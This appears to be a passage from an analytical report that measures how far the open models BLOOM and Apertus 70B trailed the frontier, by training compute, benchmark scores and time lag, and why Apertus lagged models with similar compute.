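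Some of the gap exists because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, while BLOOM was a base model. But BLOOM also trailed another base model, Megatron-Turing NLG, which was the second most accurate model in HELM.

BLOOM was not behind at predicting text, the task base models are trained for. It was one of five models that consistently predicted ordinary text best across three collections, and text-davinci-002 was not among them. A developer who reported only text prediction could have placed BLOOM at the frontier, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* found that this ability was a poor guide to accuracy on other tasks.

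BLOOM's closest match in HELM is GPT-3. If BLOOM only equalled GPT-3, its time lag was about 25 months. If BLOOM was slightly better, the earliest model known to be ahead of it is Megatron-Turing NLG, and the lag falls to nine months. We can't tell which is right from the phrase "roughly on par".

The lag on programming falls between the two. In July 2021, OpenAI published its Codex models, which it had fine-tuned on code. A Codex model with only 679 million parameters solved 16.2% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, so BLOOM was about 12 months behind. With 100 attempts per problem, BLOOM solved 55.5%. The smallest Codex model to beat that had 2.5 billion parameters and dates from the same month, so the lag is unchanged. The 13-point gap to Codex-12B probably underestimates how far BLOOM was behind the frontier, because by July 2022 OpenAI also offered the newer code-davinci-002.

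BLOOM did better in one English comparison. Given a single solved example, it matched or beat OPT on every task selected from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But the models' average scores on most of those tasks were close to chance, so the test couldn't distinguish them well.

### BLOOM in other languages

BLOOM's developers trained it on text in many languages, and it did better on multilingual tests. On the Flores-101 translation test, BLOOM was given one example translation and compared with the 615-million-parameter version of M2M-100, a specialised translation model from 2020. BLOOM had the higher BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches a human translation, in 19 of the 20 directions between Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish.

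Amazon's AlexaTM, a multilingual model from August 2022, is a better guide to the frontier. The BLOOM report lists AlexaTM's results for 12 of those directions. AlexaTM was ahead in ten, and BLOOM was on average 2.4 points behind. AlexaTM had 32 examples to learn from and BLOOM had one, so part of this difference comes from the test conditions.

The advantage did not extend to every language or test. BLOOM scored at most 1.3 on translation between Swahili and Yoruba, two languages that were scarce in its training data. On WMT14, an older test, it scored 34.2 for English-to-French translation, while M2M-100 scored 43.8. No result here includes PaLM or an OpenAI model, so BLOOM's distance from the frontier in languages other than English is unknown. BLOOM also has no arena rating from its release, because the chat arena did not exist until 2023.

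### Apertus's compute

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ given by the simple formula. The run used around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, whose graphics chip belongs to the same generation as the H100. At the H100's peak speed, this again implies 32% utilisation.

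Apertus therefore used 17 times as much compute as BLOOM, but it was much further behind the largest known run of its time than BLOOM was. It used about 1/74 as much compute as Grok 4, or between 1/220 and 1/25 if the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is right to within a factor of three. It used about 1/10 as much as GPT-5, the best-scoring model at the time, or between 1/29 and 1/3.3 if the GPT-5 estimate is right to within the same factor.

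The Apertus run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps. Even the whole machine would need about 2.6 years to supply the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The largest known training run grew about fivefold a year between PaLM and Grok 4. Growth from BLOOM to Apertus was about 2.5-fold a year, but two models from separate projects don't establish a trend for public machines.

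The first known training run at least as large as Apertus's was for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, so Apertus lagged by almost 30 months. GPT-4 used three times as much compute as Apertus, but no earlier record run was large enough to match Apertus. The growth formula gives a lag of 32 months, so the two methods agree better than they did for BLOOM.

### Apertus's scores in English

The Apertus report compares its model only with other downloadable ones, so it gives no direct score gap to GPT-5. It also includes no arena rating. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* lists no Intelligence Index score and notes that the model has no public API. *Apertus 70B Instruct*, on the price-comparison site CloudPrice, lists an index score of 7.7 and a rank of 223. It doesn't give the index version or the date of the score, so the figure can't be compared with a frontier model's.

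Some of the models in the Apertus tests also have an ECI score, which allows an indirect comparison. The team ran all the tested models in the same software. The results below are for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6% | 72.4% | 87.5% |
| Knowledge, 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7% | 57.1% | 77.8% |
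| Following instructions, English (IFEval) | 75.2% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| Following instructions, 8 languages (Multi-IFEval) | 74.7% | 71.3% | 88.7% |
| School mathematics, English (GSM8K) | 77.6% | 84.5% | 94.8% |
| School mathematics, 11 languages (MGSM) | 64.3% | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Average of six tests kept for the end | 51.4% | 50.3% | 65.8% |

The last row is the most trustworthy, because the team didn't use those six tests to make decisions during development. Apertus was behind Llama 3.3 70B on all six and about level with Llama 3.1 8B on average. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.3 70B has an ECI score of 127.5 and Llama 3.1 8B has 115.5, so Apertus should score below 127.5 and probably nearer 115.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0, so Apertus should be at least 22 points behind it and probably closer to 35.

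These scores also give a range for the time lag. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 127.6 points by April 2024, so even if Apertus were as good as Llama 3.3 70B, it would be at least 17 months behind. If it were only as good as Llama 3.1 8B, which GPT-4 had already surpassed in March 2023, the lag would be almost 30 months or more. This range is an inference from two tables, and the score for Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain (interval 104.6 to 121.0). Testing Apertus directly on the ECI's benchmarks would give a better estimate.

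GPQA, a familiar benchmark, can't replace that test here. Apertus scored 30.6% on its main set, where guessing gives 25%. The standard correction for guessing lowers that score to 7%, which is too close to zero to measure how far behind Apertus is.

Leaked benchmark questions probably don't inflate Apertus's scores much. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the report, describes filtering the later training data to remove any examples that closely matched benchmark questions. Outsiders can't check the training data of Llama or GPT-5 in the same way, so leaked questions in that data could account for some of the measured gap.

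### Apertus in other languages

Apertus compared better outside English, but mainly against the smaller Llama. It trailed Llama 3.1 8B on all three English tests in the table and led it on two of the three multilingual ones. The gap to Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed with language. It was 18 points on MMLU and 15 on Global-MMLU, and it was larger on the multilingual version of the school mathematics test than on the English one.

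The oldest model in the team's tables to beat Apertus on Global-MMLU is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024. Its base version scored 69.8%, against 58.2% for the Apertus base model. That makes the multilingual lag at least 13 months. It could be much longer, because the team tested no closed models and few models from before mid-2024.

Apertus was clearly ahead in Romansh, a Swiss national language with little text online. It scored 44.7 BLEU when translating the standard written form of Romansh into German, against 35.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Apertus also had the highest score on the multilingual version of HellaSwag, but that result looks unreliable because the scoring method probably put some chat models at a disadvantage. On the English version, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 54.9% and Apertus 78.1%, although Gemma solved 71% of MATH problems and Apertus only 31%.

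### The results together

| Yardstick | BLOOM, July 2022 | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Good for both, from published training details |
| Ratio to largest known run | 1/6.5 of PaLM | 1/74 of Grok 4 (1/220 to 1/25) | Good for BLOOM, weak for Apertus |
| Ratio to best-scoring model | Unknown | 1/10 of GPT-5 (1/29 to 1/3.3) | Weak, because OpenAI discloses no totals |
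| First run at least as large | 9 months earlier (25 if GPT-3 counts) | 30 months earlier | Fair, with few runs to match |
| Score gap in English | At least 26 to 43 percentage points on three HELM tests | At least 22 ECI points, probably nearer 35 | Fair for BLOOM, indirect for Apertus |
| Time lag in English | 9 to 25 months overall, 12 on programming | At least 17 months, probably 30 or more | Fair for BLOOM, indirect for Apertus |
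| Score gap in other languages | 2.4 BLEU behind AlexaTM; frontier gap unknown | 15 points behind Llama 3.3 70B on Global-MMLU; frontier gap unknown | Weak, developers' own tests |
| Time lag in other languages | Unknown | At least 13 months | Weak, few older models tested |
| Rank at release | Fifth of 30 at best on HELM | No usable rank | Fair for BLOOM |
| Arena rating | None, since the arena did not exist | None reported | – |

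The yardsticks roughly agree for BLOOM, which came two years after GPT-3 with slightly more compute and about the same accuracy. This also means that its developers gained little in English from two years of better training methods. One likely reason is that BLOOM had little training data for its size, with about two tokens per parameter compared with more than 200 for Apertus. Research published during BLOOM's training run indicated that such large models needed more text, but the team responded by adding only the 25 billion repeated tokens.

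Apertus's compute ratio and time lag also both put it about 30 months behind the frontier. But companies with similar compute got much better results, so compute alone doesn't seem to explain the lag.

### Why similar compute gave different scores

All the compute figures below except the one for Apertus come from Epoch AI, as do the four exact ECI scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
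|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 127.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | below 127.5, probably nearer 115.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1/120 of Grok 4's compute and Apertus used 1/74, so Apertus was closer to the frontier by compute ratio. By time lag, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least 7½ months behind and Apertus at least 17. The comparison with GPT-5 leads to the same conclusion. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, a model with a tenth of the frontier's compute and an equally good training recipe should be about 8½ months behind. The rest of Apertus's lag must come from its recipe or from errors in the estimates.

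Reinforcement learning explains part of the difference. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had received this extra training, which is known to improve mathematics and programming, and that Apertus had not. DeepSeek's models give an indication of how much it can help. DeepSeek-R1, which added reasoning training to DeepSeek-V3, scored 139.9 on the ECI, almost 7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, for about 6% more compute. But that gain is much smaller than the gap of 19 or more points between Apertus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Even before that reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of Apertus with half as much compute.

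Apertus already trailed Llama before the later stages of training. On MMLU, the Apertus base model scored 65.2% and the Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 75.9%, a gap of about 11 points. The gap between the finished models, Apertus and Llama 3.3 70B, was 18 points. The scoring method changed between the two tests, so the increase is only a rough measure of how much later training widened the gap. On an average of general language tests, the Apertus base model matched the Llama base model, 67.5% to 67.3%. This is weak evidence of equal ability, because those tests barely distinguish Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.4%.

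Training on other languages explains some of the shortfall in English, but not all of it. About 40% of the Apertus pre-training data was not in English. Even if that text did not improve the model's English at all, the remaining 60% would account for 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the 1.2 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists for Llama 3.1 8B.

Apertus's training data also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The loss in volume is small, though the missing pages could have been of higher quality than average.

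Publishing the training data does not seem to have held Apertus back. OLMo 2 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters. It averaged 58.3% on the six tests kept for the end, 7 points more than Apertus, and scored 77.9% on MMLU. Its developers did not focus on languages other than English, which hurt its score on Global-MMLU. It got 61.3% there, slightly less than Apertus.

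A newer version could help separate these explanations. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces an updated model, also trained on Alps, that reasons better and understands images and audio. Swiss AI, the initiative behind Apertus, lists a 72-billion-parameter version labelled RLVR (reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers). Testing it alongside versions from earlier training stages would show how much RLVR adds. The announcement gives no compute total or benchmark scores, so Apertus 1.5 can't yet go in the table. Project lead Imanol Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".
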